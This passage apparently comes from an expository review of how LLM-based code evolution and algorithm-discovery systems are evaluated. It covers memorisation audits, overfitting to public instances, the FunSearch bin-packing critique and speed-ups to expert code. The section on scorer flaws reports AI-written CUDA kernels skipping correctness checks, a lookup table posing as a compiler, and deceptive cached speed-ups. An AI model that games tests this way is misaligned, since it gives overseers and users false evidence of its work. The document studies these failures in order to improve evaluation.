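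The table shows the percentage of random instances that two models solved optimally. "Everyday" is the average over the three stories, and "inverted" is the textbook wording with the rules reversed.

| Model and method | Problem | Textbook | Everyday | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, written reasoning | Colouring | 60.0 | 55.3 | 0.7 |
| | Knapsack | 50.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| | Salesman | 37.3 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
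| GPT-4o, code that calls Gurobi | Colouring | 56.0 | 12.2 | 14.7 |
| | Knapsack | 89.3 | 81.8 | 88.7 |
| | Salesman | 86.0 | 48.9 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, written reasoning | Colouring | 100.0 | 97.1 | 38.0 |
| | Knapsack | 62.7 | 62.4 | 67.3 |
| | Salesman | 34.7 | 22.7 | 28.0 |

The instances were new, so no model could have stored their answers. The study instead measures how far a model's ability to handle a problem class depends on familiar wording. The everyday stories lowered GPT-4o's score by only 2 to 9 percentage points when it reasoned in text, but by 44 points on colouring and 37 on the travelling salesman problem when it had to write a formulation for Gurobi. The larger drops are more worrying for a firm, which would normally use a solver and describe its problem in its own terms.

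The collapse on inverted colouring is harder to interpret. Across the three problems, only 10% of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted instances would have been optimal for the textbook version, which counts against the explanation that it answered the textbook question out of habit. The inverted rule applies to points without a link, but the text lists only the links, so the model first has to work out which pairs are unlinked. This extra step could account for part of the drop, although Duchnowski and colleagues consider the two versions equally difficult because the same colouring solves both.

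DeepSeek-R1, the stronger reasoner, did not consistently score higher with textbook wording, though its scores varied a lot between versions. The name of the underlying textbook problem appeared in its output in about 70% of cases. Many of its failures were unrelated to wording. In a sample of 100 of its failed attempts at written reasoning, 93 ran out of space before settling on an answer.

Nobody appears to have published the same test with 2026 models, and the related studies disagree. In *When Words Change the Model*, Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) rewrote eleven well-known constraint problems and asked three models to formulate them. Claude 4 gave correct formulations for all eleven originals, for eight after a change of story, and for two after the researchers also added distracting sentences. One rewrite turned a car factory into a maker of knapsacks with accessories. All three models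 then merged the separate orders for each type into a single total, a mistake none had made with cars. All three could also complete the original description from its first half, which suggests they had seen it in training.

The effect of the distractions is weaker evidence about memory. One added sentence said that a company wanted to maximise what each knapsack could hold, and the researchers marked a model wrong for treating this as a goal. A human consultant might well have treated it as one too. *OPT-Engine* (2026) found that accuracy mostly held up when the wording became more complicated but fell substantially when even simple constraints were added. The paper suggests that models may rely on familiar formulations, although extra constraints also make a problem harder for someone who has memorised nothing. On probability problems, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*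 (2026) reports an average relative fall of 34% when a new story disguised a well-known problem.

### The memory audit in FrontierOR

*FrontierOR* checked whether the models already knew the 180 papers behind its tasks by giving each model only a paper's title and asking it to describe the problem and the algorithm. OpenAI's Codex, which had the full paper, flagged the paper for that model if it judged that the reply contained accurate details the model was unlikely to have guessed from the title.

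The makers then rescored every model on the 74 tasks that were not flagged for any model. The scores below are for quality-time efficiency, the share of large instances on which a program roughly matches Gurobi's answer without taking longer.

| Model | Papers flagged | All 180 tasks | 74 unflagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 103 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
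| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 8 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Claude Fable 5 seemed to recognise more than half the papers, yet removing the flagged tasks raised its score slightly. The same removal lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by about a third, although it seemed to recognise almost none of the papers. Memory cannot explain most of that fall. No model scored above 0.47 on the tasks flagged for it, and if DeepSeek-R1 had scored 0.47 on its own six, removing just those would have lowered its overall score only to about 0.15. The other removed tasks were probably easier for it than the tasks that remained, perhaps because well-known papers tend to study more standard problems.

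Claude Fable 5's overall score rose slightly, but the share of instances on which it found a good answer fell from 60% to 57%. The score rose because more of its good answers on the remaining tasks came at least as fast as Gurobi's. The published figures imply that it found good answers on about 62% of instances from the papers it seemed to know and 57% of the rest. Memory, the mix of tasks or both may explain that difference. Knowing the paper helped much less than one might expect, because the model still had to turn the algorithm into a correct and fast program.

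A title-only audit can miss much of what a model knows. A model may not recognise a title but still recognise the problem from its full description. It may have learned the algorithm from a textbook, a later paper or a code repository without linking it to the original title. It may answer one question about a paper vaguely but describe the paper in detail if asked differently. The audit can also flag a task wrongly, because a knowledgeable model can sometimes infer the method from the title and because the judge is itself a language model. The benchmark's makers accept that a model may not have used what it knew on a flagged task, and that it may have seen an unflagged task before.

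The audit also checks only for remembered algorithms. A programmer who had read all 180 papers would be useful to a firm, so the flags matter mainly to people who treat the score as evidence that a model can design an algorithm without having seen one like it.

### Fresh, dated, hidden and live tests

Generating new instances is the easiest remedy for remembered answers, and it works well. But developers can train a model on the same kind of instance. In *NP-Engine* (2025), training on generated problems raised a small Qwen model's success rate from 29.6% to 93.1% on problems of the same kinds. The model had learned a real skill, but its score on fresh instances from the same generators would be weak evidence of its ability on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

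Some researchers use only problems published after a model's training data ends, but newer models may have trained on those problems. *AlgoSkill* (2026) collected 40 contest problems from after 1 August 2024, which were new only to the oldest model it tested, Llama 3.1 8B. The newer models scored higher, but this could reflect greater ability or exposure to the problems. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (2024) could treat AHC039, the polygon contest, as an unseen problem because Google had released the model before the contest took place on 10 November 2024. Newer systems are still tested on the same contest, although their models may have trained on its problem and solutions.

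Researchers can also use dates to look for contamination in existing results. Imajuku and colleagues plotted each model's performance on ALE-Bench against the date of the contest and saw no notable change around the model's training cutoff. A contest organiser also read all 12 AI programs that had reached a performance of 2,000 with long refinement, and found none close enough to a human entry to suggest copying. This is good evidence about the models of early 2025, but not about newer models, which may have trained on all 40 contests. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published scientific findings, also found no consistent advantage on older tasks, but warns that a paper's date does not show for certain whether it was in the training data.

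*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Claude Opus 5 whose programs would have come first in seven past AtCoder contests. Those contests were public, so remembered solutions could have helped. On two of them, including the courier problem AHC006, the programs also outscored every entry submitted after the contest. Copying alone cannot outscore every existing entry, but a model could do so by improving a program it remembered.

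Hidden tests stay useful for longer, but only if they remain hidden. *FrontierOR* has since released its code and data, so future models may train on them. Keeping everything private would have prevented outsiders from checking the tasks for errors. Hiding the instances also does not stop a model from recalling a well-known algorithm when it reads the problem description.

Live contests offer the best protection against remembered answers, but each works only once, because a model released a month later cannot take the same test under the same conditions. The few problems in one contest also give only a rough measure of ability. Even on a new problem, an old method such as simulated annealing often works.

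Researchers can also study how a program reached its score. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) replays the steps behind high-scoring programs, changing constants, removing parts or substituting another model. It finds that only some of the gains come from new algorithmic structure, while others can come from retuning a program or recombining ideas the model had already learned. This takes far more work than reading a leaderboard, but it addresses originality directly.

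### Records in prompts and on the web

Even a model that has not memorised a record can be given it in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle-packing problem states that the best known sum of radii is 2.635. Gideoni and colleagues used models whose training data ended in January 2025, months before AlphaEvolve's results came out, so the models could not have memorised those results. Quoting a recent record in the prompt partly removes that protection.

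Georgiev and colleagues found that a hint containing only a number, with no coordinates, can greatly improve a system's result. They asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a plane of $q^2$ points, where $q$ is the square of a prime. In such a set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve could leave out only about $q \log q$ points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, and it eventually found several ways to do so. For $q = 10{,}201$, ignoring constants, that is about eleven times as many points. The hint may have led the system to keep searching, or it may have helped the model recall a published construction of that size, but the result doesn't show which.

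Access to a record is less of a problem when the aim is to beat it. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a system that fetches current records from Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings, and uses them as targets. The system broke ten of them, and a packing that beats the record is new even if the system had the old value. The same information would distort a test that awards points for coming close to the record.

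Web access poses a greater risk because an agent can find the construction itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier check looked for web addresses on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, but mainly catches obvious cases. An agent could find the same answer in a paper or blog post.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues allowed web search on only two of their tasks, the first and second autocorrelation inequalities, for both their own system and CORAL. On the first, where lower is better, their system reached 1.50274, against CORAL's 1.50282, and took first place on a public leaderboard. The bound is a new mathematical result even if the system started from a construction it found online. But it improves on CORAL's by only about 0.005%, and a system that can look up earlier constructions may only need to refine one of them.

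## Whether a better score means a better algorithm

A score can mislead even when memorisation played no part in it. When code evolution picks the best of hundreds of programs, the winner may contain a better idea, or it may have won because its numerical settings happen to suit the development instances, because it was lucky on them, or because the scorer has a flaw. Researchers call it overfitting when a gain on the development instances disappears on new ones.

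### Picking the best of 100 programs

Suppose a firm has 100 versions of a delivery program and scores each one on the same 50 past days. Over many years every version would average 100 points. Over any 50 days, though, each version's average is off by a random amount, typically about 2 points. If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 100 averages will be about 105. The firm would see a 5% improvement where there is none, or 6.5% with 1,000 versions.

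Luck can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 100 versions truly averages 102, it gets the highest score only about 8% of the time. Scoring on 800 days instead of 50 cuts the typical error to half a point, and the better version then comes first about 91% of the time.

Running the winner again on the same 50 days won't reveal the mistake, because a program that makes no random choices will score 105 again. The firm needs to test it on new days. Code evolution makes the problem worse, since the lucky program becomes a parent and its descendants can inherit whatever made it fit those 50 days.

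Gideoni and colleagues saw a similar effect when search methods designed scaffolds (sequences of model calls) for answering competition mathematics questions. The methods selected the best-scoring scaffolds after only three noisy evaluations, and those scaffolds' scores fell when the researchers evaluated them ten times.

Mathematical records are different. Circle packing, for example, has a single instance, so a valid packing with a larger sum of radii is better however the program found it. The only doubt is how much of the improvement to credit to new ideas.

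### What 121 runs changed

Pelleriti and colleagues, in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded the programs from 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The runs used five language models and four frameworks: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA, which has a model write down lessons from earlier attempts. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical and ten came from ALE-Bench. A language model then labelled each change from parent program to child program with one or more of nine kinds of edit.

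| Kind of edit | What changes |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | numerical settings |
| Local refinement | details within an existing routine |
| Architectural change | a core part of the algorithm gives way to a different approach |
| Composition | a new component joins the existing ones |
| Efficiency | the same output takes less time |
| Bug fix | an error disappears |
| Pruning | a part of the program disappears |
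| Refactor | the code's layout, but not its behaviour |
| External dependency | an outside software library comes in or goes out |

Tuning was the most common kind of edit, but other kinds were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for architectural changes as for other edits, and 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits. The ratio for external-library edits was 3.58, but it is based on only 104 edits, and this was the only kind of edit for which the model's labels failed a check against a human's.

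These odds compare each program with its own parent, and it is easier to improve a weak parent than to set a new record for the run. The four kinds of edit most over-represented among those that set records were efficiency, external libraries, tuning and composition. Architectural change was not among them. Tuning therefore produced many failures but also a good share of the records.

The runs also repeatedly restored code they had removed. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added to a program were ones the search had earlier deleted from the same family of programs. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, the search replaced a cooling rate of 0.99992 with 0.99988, restored the old value within a few rounds, deleted it again and then restored it once more. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

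The 30% probably overstates the waste. The main text describes these lines as identical to the deleted ones, but an appendix says the figure also counts lines that differ only in their numbers and lines that contain only comments or spaces. Returning to an earlier setting can also make sense, because a setting that failed in one program may work in another.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how repeatable the breakthroughs were. They took the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs and ran each prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, and the new programs typically reached 76% of the original's score. The records therefore depended partly on luck in what the model happened to write. This does not mean that the programs' scores were also luck, because a good program stays good on new instances however unlikely the model was to write it.

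### The tuning gap

The study's most useful measurement separates a program's structure from its settings. Write a program as $p = s(\theta)$, where $s$ is the sequence of steps and $\theta$ is the list of numbers that control them. In simulated annealing, for example, $\theta$ includes the starting temperature and the cooling rate. If $f$ is the score, the best that a fixed structure $s_0$ can do through tuning alone is

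$$f^*_{\text{BO}}(s_0) = \max_{\theta} f(s_0(\theta)).$$

The tuning gap is the difference between this ceiling and the best score of the whole evolutionary run:

$$\Delta(s_0) = f^*_{\text{evo}} - f^*_{\text{BO}}(s_0).$$

Suppose a program from the middle of a run scores 0.80 and the run ends at 0.90. If tuning alone raises the middle program to 0.88, the gap to the final score is 0.02, so only 0.02 of the later 0.10 gain required a change in structure. If tuning raises it to 0.91, the gap is negative, and the firm could have stopped the run there and tuned that program instead.

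To estimate how far tuning could raise a program's score, Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model choose up to eight settings and a sensible range for each. A Bayesian optimiser, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, then ran the program 24 times. On mathematical tasks, 13 of 15 intermediate programs tuned this way matched or beat the final best score of the run they came from. The most extreme case was the Heilbronn problem, where 100 rounds of evolution had reached 0.521 and tuning an intermediate program from the same run reached 0.886.

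The result is strong evidence against crediting the late rounds of these runs with new ideas. It provides little evidence about the early rounds, because the intermediate programs already contained any earlier structural changes. It also covers only 15 of the 36 programs the researchers tuned, since they did not compare the rest with the final best. The tuning was rough, improving 22 of the 36 programs and leaving six worse than they had been with their original settings. A more thorough search would find better scores for the tuned programs, and therefore smaller gaps between them and the final best.

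The gap can also be large. Changing the settings of the slower bin-packing program in *FrontierOR* would not have turned it into the one that used column generation.

### Public and private scores on ALE-Bench

ALE-Bench's private instances allow a direct check for overfitting. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the starting and final programs on these instances for 30 run-problem pairs.

| Framework | Pairings | Public and private both rose | Public rose, private fell | No private change |
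|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The paper's counts show that three of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, although its text says two. The rate was 38% for EvoX and 33% for both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Each framework had so few problems that one different result could change how many frameworks reach 30%.

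The sizes of the changes are more informative. Six of the nine falls were of 69 rating points or less, small enough on ALE-Bench's scale to be noise, but the other three were serious. On the problem AHC024, ShinkaEvolve's private performance fell by 1,610 points, while OpenEvolve's rose by 1,606. OpenEvolve's private performance also rose by 1,735 points on AHC026 and fell by 1,995 on AHC046. The public score rose in all four cases, so a user could not have used it to tell which programs to reject.

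*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a different search method. Three models worked on ten ALE-Bench problems for 100 steps, with three runs of each combination. In 46.8% of cases, the public score improved but the private score did not. With the basic method, the rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 55.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex. The researchers call this reward hacking. The term often suggests deliberate cheating, but on ALE-Bench they mean overfitting to a limited set of public instances.

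Having the model review its own progress for signs of overfitting gave no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench. When it did so after every improvement, the rate of overfitting rose from 44.1% to 64.8%, though the rates varied a lot between runs. A model that sees only public scores has little evidence for judging whether a gain is real.

### Bin packing beyond the original instances

FunSearch's success on bin packing is among the most cited results in the field and the most closely scrutinised. In the online version of the problem, items arrive one at a time and the program has to put each into a bin immediately. A classic rule called Best Fit chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch produced rules that beat Best Fit on instances where all item sizes between 20 and 100 were equally likely, and on instances where the sizes followed a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use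 to model real data.

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared three of FunSearch's rules and two from a later system, EoH, with five hand-designed rules. They used a much wider range of instances, 6,064 from 12 collections. The table shows how many bins two of the rules used beyond a theoretical minimum.

| Rule | Weibull instances with 10,000 items | Average over the 12 collections |
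|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 4.00% | 5.85% |
| FunSearch's Weibull rule | 0.37% | 113.21% |

The FunSearch rule wasted less than a tenth as much as Best Fit on the kind of instance the rule evolved for. But it used more than twice the minimum number of bins on other kinds, and Best Fit ranked first overall.

This was a severe test, because the Weibull rule evolved with bins of capacity 100 and the bins in one collection held up to 1.5 million units. A warehouse whose parcels keep the same mix of sizes would still do better with the specialised rule. The other evolved rules also coped better with change. One that FunSearch evolved on evenly spread sizes came second of the ten, close behind Best Fit on most collections. A rule from EoH came fourth and was the best of all on a Weibull collection whose settings differed from those it evolved on.

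Sim and colleagues also retuned the numbers in the evolved rules. Average results over the whole benchmark barely moved, from a loss of 2.5% to a gain of 0.9%, and they suggested that no amount of tuning could help rules this specialised. The evidence does not establish this, because they retuned each rule on the kind of instance it already suited, and tuning on the new kinds might have worked.

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) is the closest thing to a reply. It supports that suspicion, though it is even more critical of FunSearch, and it explains why the evolved rules win. For example, suppose bins hold 150 units, items are at least 20 units, and an item of size 40 arrives when two open bins have 55 and 70 units left. Best Fit chooses the bin with 55, leaving 15 units that no later item can fill. FunSearch's rule chooses the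 other bin, leaving 30 units that a later item might use. The rule accepts a fit that is nearly perfect or leaves plenty of space, and avoids anything in between.

They turned this idea into a rule with two thresholds, $a$ and $b$. The rule puts an item in the tightest bin that can hold it if that would leave at most $a$ units free. Otherwise, it uses a bin that would have more than about $b$ units left, or opens a new bin if there is none. With $a = 5$ and $b = 24$, the rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's on the evenly spread sizes and 2.71% fewer than Best Fit. A version for the Weibull instances beat FunSearch's rule on them by 0.12%. All the experiments, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment.

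The two-threshold rule also beat the evolved rules on other distributions, but the comparison was unequal because Herrmann and Pallez chose new thresholds for each distribution and left the evolved rules unchanged. When few items arrive, both the two-threshold rule and the evolved rules keep space free for items that never come, and Best Fit can do better.

Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the bin-packing result is not a mathematical discovery. They found no earlier research on these distributions, so FunSearch had outperformed general-purpose rules on a problem that specialists had not tried to solve. Half of one evolved program had no effect, and they could explain another program only by watching what it did. The evolved programs did contain a useful idea, but people had to extract it, and Herrmann and Pallez accept that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find their own.

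Researchers still test on familiar instances despite this criticism. *HiFo-Prompt* (2025), which appeared seven months after Sim and colleagues' study, claims better generalisation based only on results for Weibull instances, with five for each combination of bin capacity and number of items. *GigaEvo* (2025) reports a new record on the Weibull distribution, cutting the excess from FunSearch's 0.68% to 0.55%. This may be a real gain for such instances, but it does not address Sim and colleagues' objection.

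### A flaw in the scorer

A program can also score well without doing the task. The best-known case involves CUDA kernels, small programs that each run one operation on Nvidia's graphics processors. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that used code evolution to write kernels, and claimed that these kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard software library for AI.

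Outsiders could not reproduce the speed-ups. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes a statement from later that month in which the company said the system had found a memory-related flaw in the scoring code. In a number of cases, the flaw let kernels avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana AI apologised, closed many of the loopholes and promised a revised paper. The system needed no instruction to exploit the flaw, because a kernel that skips its work is very fast and selection for speed will favour it whenever the scoring code accepts it.

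In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an updated system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark for writing kernels. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with known flaws. Their new scorer runs each kernel with several inputs and starting states and measures time in more than one way.

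Flawed tasks were part of the problem. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's makers, describes a task whose calculation always produced all ones. A kernel that outputs ones without calculating anything would be correct on that task but useless. The makers fixed such tasks and added more varied random inputs.

They also recommend comparing results with the hardware's limits. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations, and the graphics processor in their example can perform at most 990 trillion per second. Any kernel that seems to finish in less than about 0.14 milliseconds must therefore be exploiting an error. Proven bounds provide a similar check for combinatorial problems. In the three-item knapsack, no packing can be worth more than 49.2, so a score of 55 would point to a broken scorer.

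Fixing a scorer does not remove invalid results recorded before the fix. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its kernels with Sakana AI's public archive of about 30,000. For each task, this required reviewing the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and, if it gamed the test, rejecting it and moving on to the next fastest.

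Longer searches have more chances to exploit such flaws. In a KernelBench experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of tasks on which a kernel ran faster by itself but did not speed up the training of a full AI model. That share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Not all of these kernels exploited a flaw, since a real speed-up in one operation can have no noticeable effect on a larger program. Other cases were blatant, such as a "compiler" in a separate set of programming tasks that was a 2,900-line table matching the test inputs to stored answers.

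### Gains that held on new tests

Some gains do hold on new instances. OpenEvolve's gains of more than 1,600 points on two ALE-Bench problems were measured on private instances, as was ShinkaEvolve's gain of 2,194 points on AHC015. In *FrontierOR*, revision with feedback also raised held-out scores, though by less than it raised scores on the development instances. FunSearch's rules beat Best Fit on new instances drawn from the distributions they had evolved on, which is enough for some users.

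The odds of 1.55 refer to development scores, which weakens the evidence for architectural changes. In one example, an EvoX run on AHC016 raised its public score considerably by calculating a suitable size from a formula instead of testing many candidates. When the researchers re-scored EvoX on that problem's private instances, its performance fell by one point.

Results for kernels were also mixed. Lange and colleagues optimised kernels for one input size and then tested them on others. The speed-up shrank on two simple operations but held on a block from ResNet, a widely used image-recognition network. There may have been little room to speed up the simpler operations except by tailoring the kernels to a particular size.

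Some evidence also suggests that selection by score need not make exploitation more common. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote the software around an AI agent and kept versions that earned better grades. On 38 kernel tests not used in the selection, later versions exploited the scorer less often than earlier ones. The paper does not identify which rewrites caused the decline, so other developers cannot yet reproduce it. In *SpecBench*'s main tests, stronger models also had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although even the best model had a gap.

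### What to publish with a score

A sound evaluation of a heuristic that has to work on new instances uses three separate sets of instances. For bin packing, *X-evolve* (2025) evolves rules on a training set, chooses among them on a validation set, and reports the winner's result on a test set. Choosing among the rules on the test set could inflate the reported result, because the best scorer of many may simply have been lucky on those instances. Researchers who change the system after seeing the test result need a new test set.

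The test set should contain enough instances that the likely error is smaller than the claimed improvement. It should also include some kinds of instances that the system did not train on. A specialised rule can fail on these and still be worth publishing if the paper states where the rule stops working.

A paper should also report how many programs were scored and how many separate runs were done, with the average result next to the best one. It should compare the result with that of a simple rule tuned with equal care. If researchers claim that evolution found a new method, they should tune the starting program and at least one intermediate program, and publish the tuning gap. This took 24 evaluations in Pelleriti and colleagues' study, which is few compared with a run of 100 rounds, each of which also needs a call to a language model.

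To guard against flaws in the scorer, someone should check the winning answers with a separately written program, compare them with any proven bounds, and read the code. Stanford's researchers advise inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand even after every automatic check, because new exploits keep appearing as they fix old ones.

Anyone can check the published construction that sets a mathematical record, so the record doesn't need to be tested on held-out instances. The researchers need the tuning comparison only if they also claim that the program that found the construction contains a new idea.

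## Whether gains carry over to scientific computing and working systems

A program can beat its rivals on new instances without saving anyone time or money. Gains in programs that scientists and companies already run are more direct evidence of practical benefit, because they help the people who depend on those programs. Many scientific programs rely on numerical libraries, which are collections of ready-made routines for jobs such as solving equations or analysing signals.

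### Speeding up numerical routines

Many of the 154 speed-up tasks in AlgoTune involve such routines. According to Epoch AI, specialists contributed the tasks, and the reference programs come from popular libraries such as SciPy and scikit-learn. For each task, a model repeatedly edits a program, runs it, measures which parts are slow and checks the output until its budget runs out. It is scored on its fastest version that passes correctness tests on held-out inputs.

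One task is to repair a matrix that cannot be right. Suppose an analyst with patchy data estimates that two shares each have a variance of 1 and that their covariance, which measures how far they move together, is 2. The estimates form the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An investor who bought one share and bet against the other would have a portfolio with variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 2 = −2, and a variance can't be negative. The task is to find the closest matrix without this fault. The standard method splits $A$ into simple parts:

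$$A = 3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The multipliers 3 and −1 are the eigenvalues of $A$. Dropping the part with the negative eigenvalue leaves a matrix whose four entries are all 1.5, which gives the investor's portfolio a variance of 0.

A program can do this faster without any new mathematics. A routine designed for symmetric matrices like $A$ does less work than one that accepts every kind of matrix. Putting the parts back together can also take fewer operations. For a matrix with 1,000 rows, multiplying by a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues takes a billion multiplications, while scaling each column by its eigenvalue gives the same result with a million.

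Dria's *Towards Open Evolutionary Agents*, a company's account of code evolution on 30 AlgoTune tasks, reports speed-ups on this task of 32.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 41.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 41.9 for Qwen3-Coder 480B. It was each model's best task in those runs, which had overall scores between 1.41 and 1.64. Gemma did about as well as Qwen3-Coder, a model many times its size, so the reference program was probably easy to improve.

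The best run scored 2.04 overall, even with a speed-up of 95.78 on counting the separate parts of a network. AlgoTune's score is a harmonic mean, which gives such an outlier little weight. If the other 29 speed-ups were equal, each would be about 1.97, and the ordinary average of all 30 would be 5.1.

In AlgoTune's first results, from 2025, o4-mini had the highest overall score, 1.72. The AlgoTune paper, *Can Language Models Speed Up General-Purpose Numerical Programs?* (2025), also reports that the models found no novel algorithms. Most of the gains therefore came from better libraries, compiled code and removing wasted work.

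The 1.72 figure predates much stronger models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AlgoTune*, a collection of results for 18 models, listed the benchmark in July 2026 as not yet saturated, meaning models still had room to improve. But its pass rates don't measure how much time current models save, because it counts any speed-up of 1.0 or more as a success, and a model could pass by returning the reference program unchanged.

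Even a large speed-up may barely affect a whole program. If a routine takes a share $f$ of the total running time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the program's running time falls by

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right).$$

If the matrix repair takes 5% of an analyst's program, a speed-up of 41.9 shortens the whole run by only 4.9%.

Two other benchmarks compare models' speed-ups with those that programmers have already achieved in widely used software. In GSO, according to Epoch AI, a model succeeds if it reaches at least 95% of the programmer's speed-up. SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks from nine Python projects, including NumPy and pandas. Its score is the model's speed-up divided by the expert's, so a model that doubles the speed where the expert quadrupled it scores 0.5. The model receives the entire codebase and has to find the slow part itself, which is closer to a maintainer's job than rewriting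 a single function.

GSO has since added a score that penalises deceptive speed-ups, because the top models sometimes produced them. One trick is to store an answer and return it when the same input is repeated. This can be sensible if users often repeat their inputs, but it doesn't help them if only the timing test repeats inputs.

### Minimum cuts in expert code

Library routines have to serve many purposes, so they often leave room for improvement on any one of them. Code that specialists have spent years tuning for one problem is a more demanding reference. VieCut is an open-source program of this kind for the minimum cut problem, which asks for the cheapest set of links whose removal splits a network in two. Engineers use minimum cuts to study the reliability of networks, and some exact solvers for the travelling salesman problem compute them repeatedly. On real networks, VieCut had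 already outperformed the previous fastest programs by factors of up to 2.5 on one thread and 12.9 in parallel. (A thread is one stream of work on a processor.)

VieCut shrinks a network by merging points that do not need to be separated to find a minimum cut. If the best cut found so far has weight 5 and a link between two points has weight 7, any cut that separates those points has weight at least 7, so the program can merge them without losing a better cut.

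Bader, Chhabra and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Engineering*, gave this code to Claude Opus 5 with instructions to make it faster. Three members of the team had written the original. The agent followed a fixed cycle:

1. It worked out where the program spent its time.
2. It proposed one change and predicted how much the change would help.
3. It made the change and checked a set of assertions, which are conditions that correct code must satisfy.
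4. It ran the new version on 53 networks.
5. It kept the change or undid it, and recorded the reason.

The agent could rewrite any part of the program but could not change the networks or the method of measurement. It kept a change only if the geometric mean of the running times fell, every run finished and every minimum cut matched the original program's. A change that sped up the program on one network but slowed it on the rest would therefore usually be rejected. The agent kept 23 of its 44 changes, and model use cost about $350 in total.

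| Networks | Speed-up on one thread | Speed-up on 32 threads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from real web and social networks | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| 33 generated | 6.26 | 127 |
| All | 3.44 | 21.49 |

(The original program failed on four generated networks with 32 threads, so the last column leaves those out.)

The experts had tuned VieCut on real networks, where the agent found only modest further gains. Most of the generated networks are worst cases for this type of method, in which only two points merge per round, and they exposed assumptions in the original design. For example, the queue that decides which point to process next kept a separate bucket for every possible priority up to the value of the best cut. This worked well when cuts were small, but one network with 8,000 points had a minimum cut of 160 million, and the empty buckets alone took up about 200 GiB of memory. The agent switched to a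 queue whose size depends on the number of points. On that network, the running time fell from 215 seconds to 3.5, and memory use fell from 202 GiB to 2.2.

This fix required no new algorithm, and Bader and colleagues say the agent invented none. Much of the rest was standard performance engineering, such as storing less data for each link. A few changes affected how the method searches. For example, with 32 threads the program now tries two ways of dividing the search and keeps the better one, because one is about ten times faster on random networks and the other is several times faster on real ones.

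Matching the original answer on 53 networks does not prove that a program is always correct, so a person also read and checked all 23 changes. But Bader and colleagues have so far measured the speed-ups only on the 53 networks that the agent used for tuning. They argue that overfitting is limited because the largest gains come from removing work that grows with the size of the problem. This argument is convincing for the queue but weaker for the 10,000-point cut-off that determines how the new program handles small networks.

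In November 2026, the algorithm engineering group at Heidelberg University, which includes several of the paper's authors, released new versions of two programs improved in this way. VieCut now finds exact minimum cuts 8.9 times faster with identical results. KaHIP, which divides a network into parts with few links between them, is 3.9 times faster in its main partitioning program with unchanged quality. The announcement does not list the test networks. Because the earlier speedups ranged from 1.28 to 127 times, a VieCut user with ordinary web networks may see much less than 8.9. The KaHIP result is also harder to check because its partitioning method is a heuristic, so a faster version can return different divisions. "Unchanged quality" must therefore describe results over a set of networks, and some of those results may be worse.

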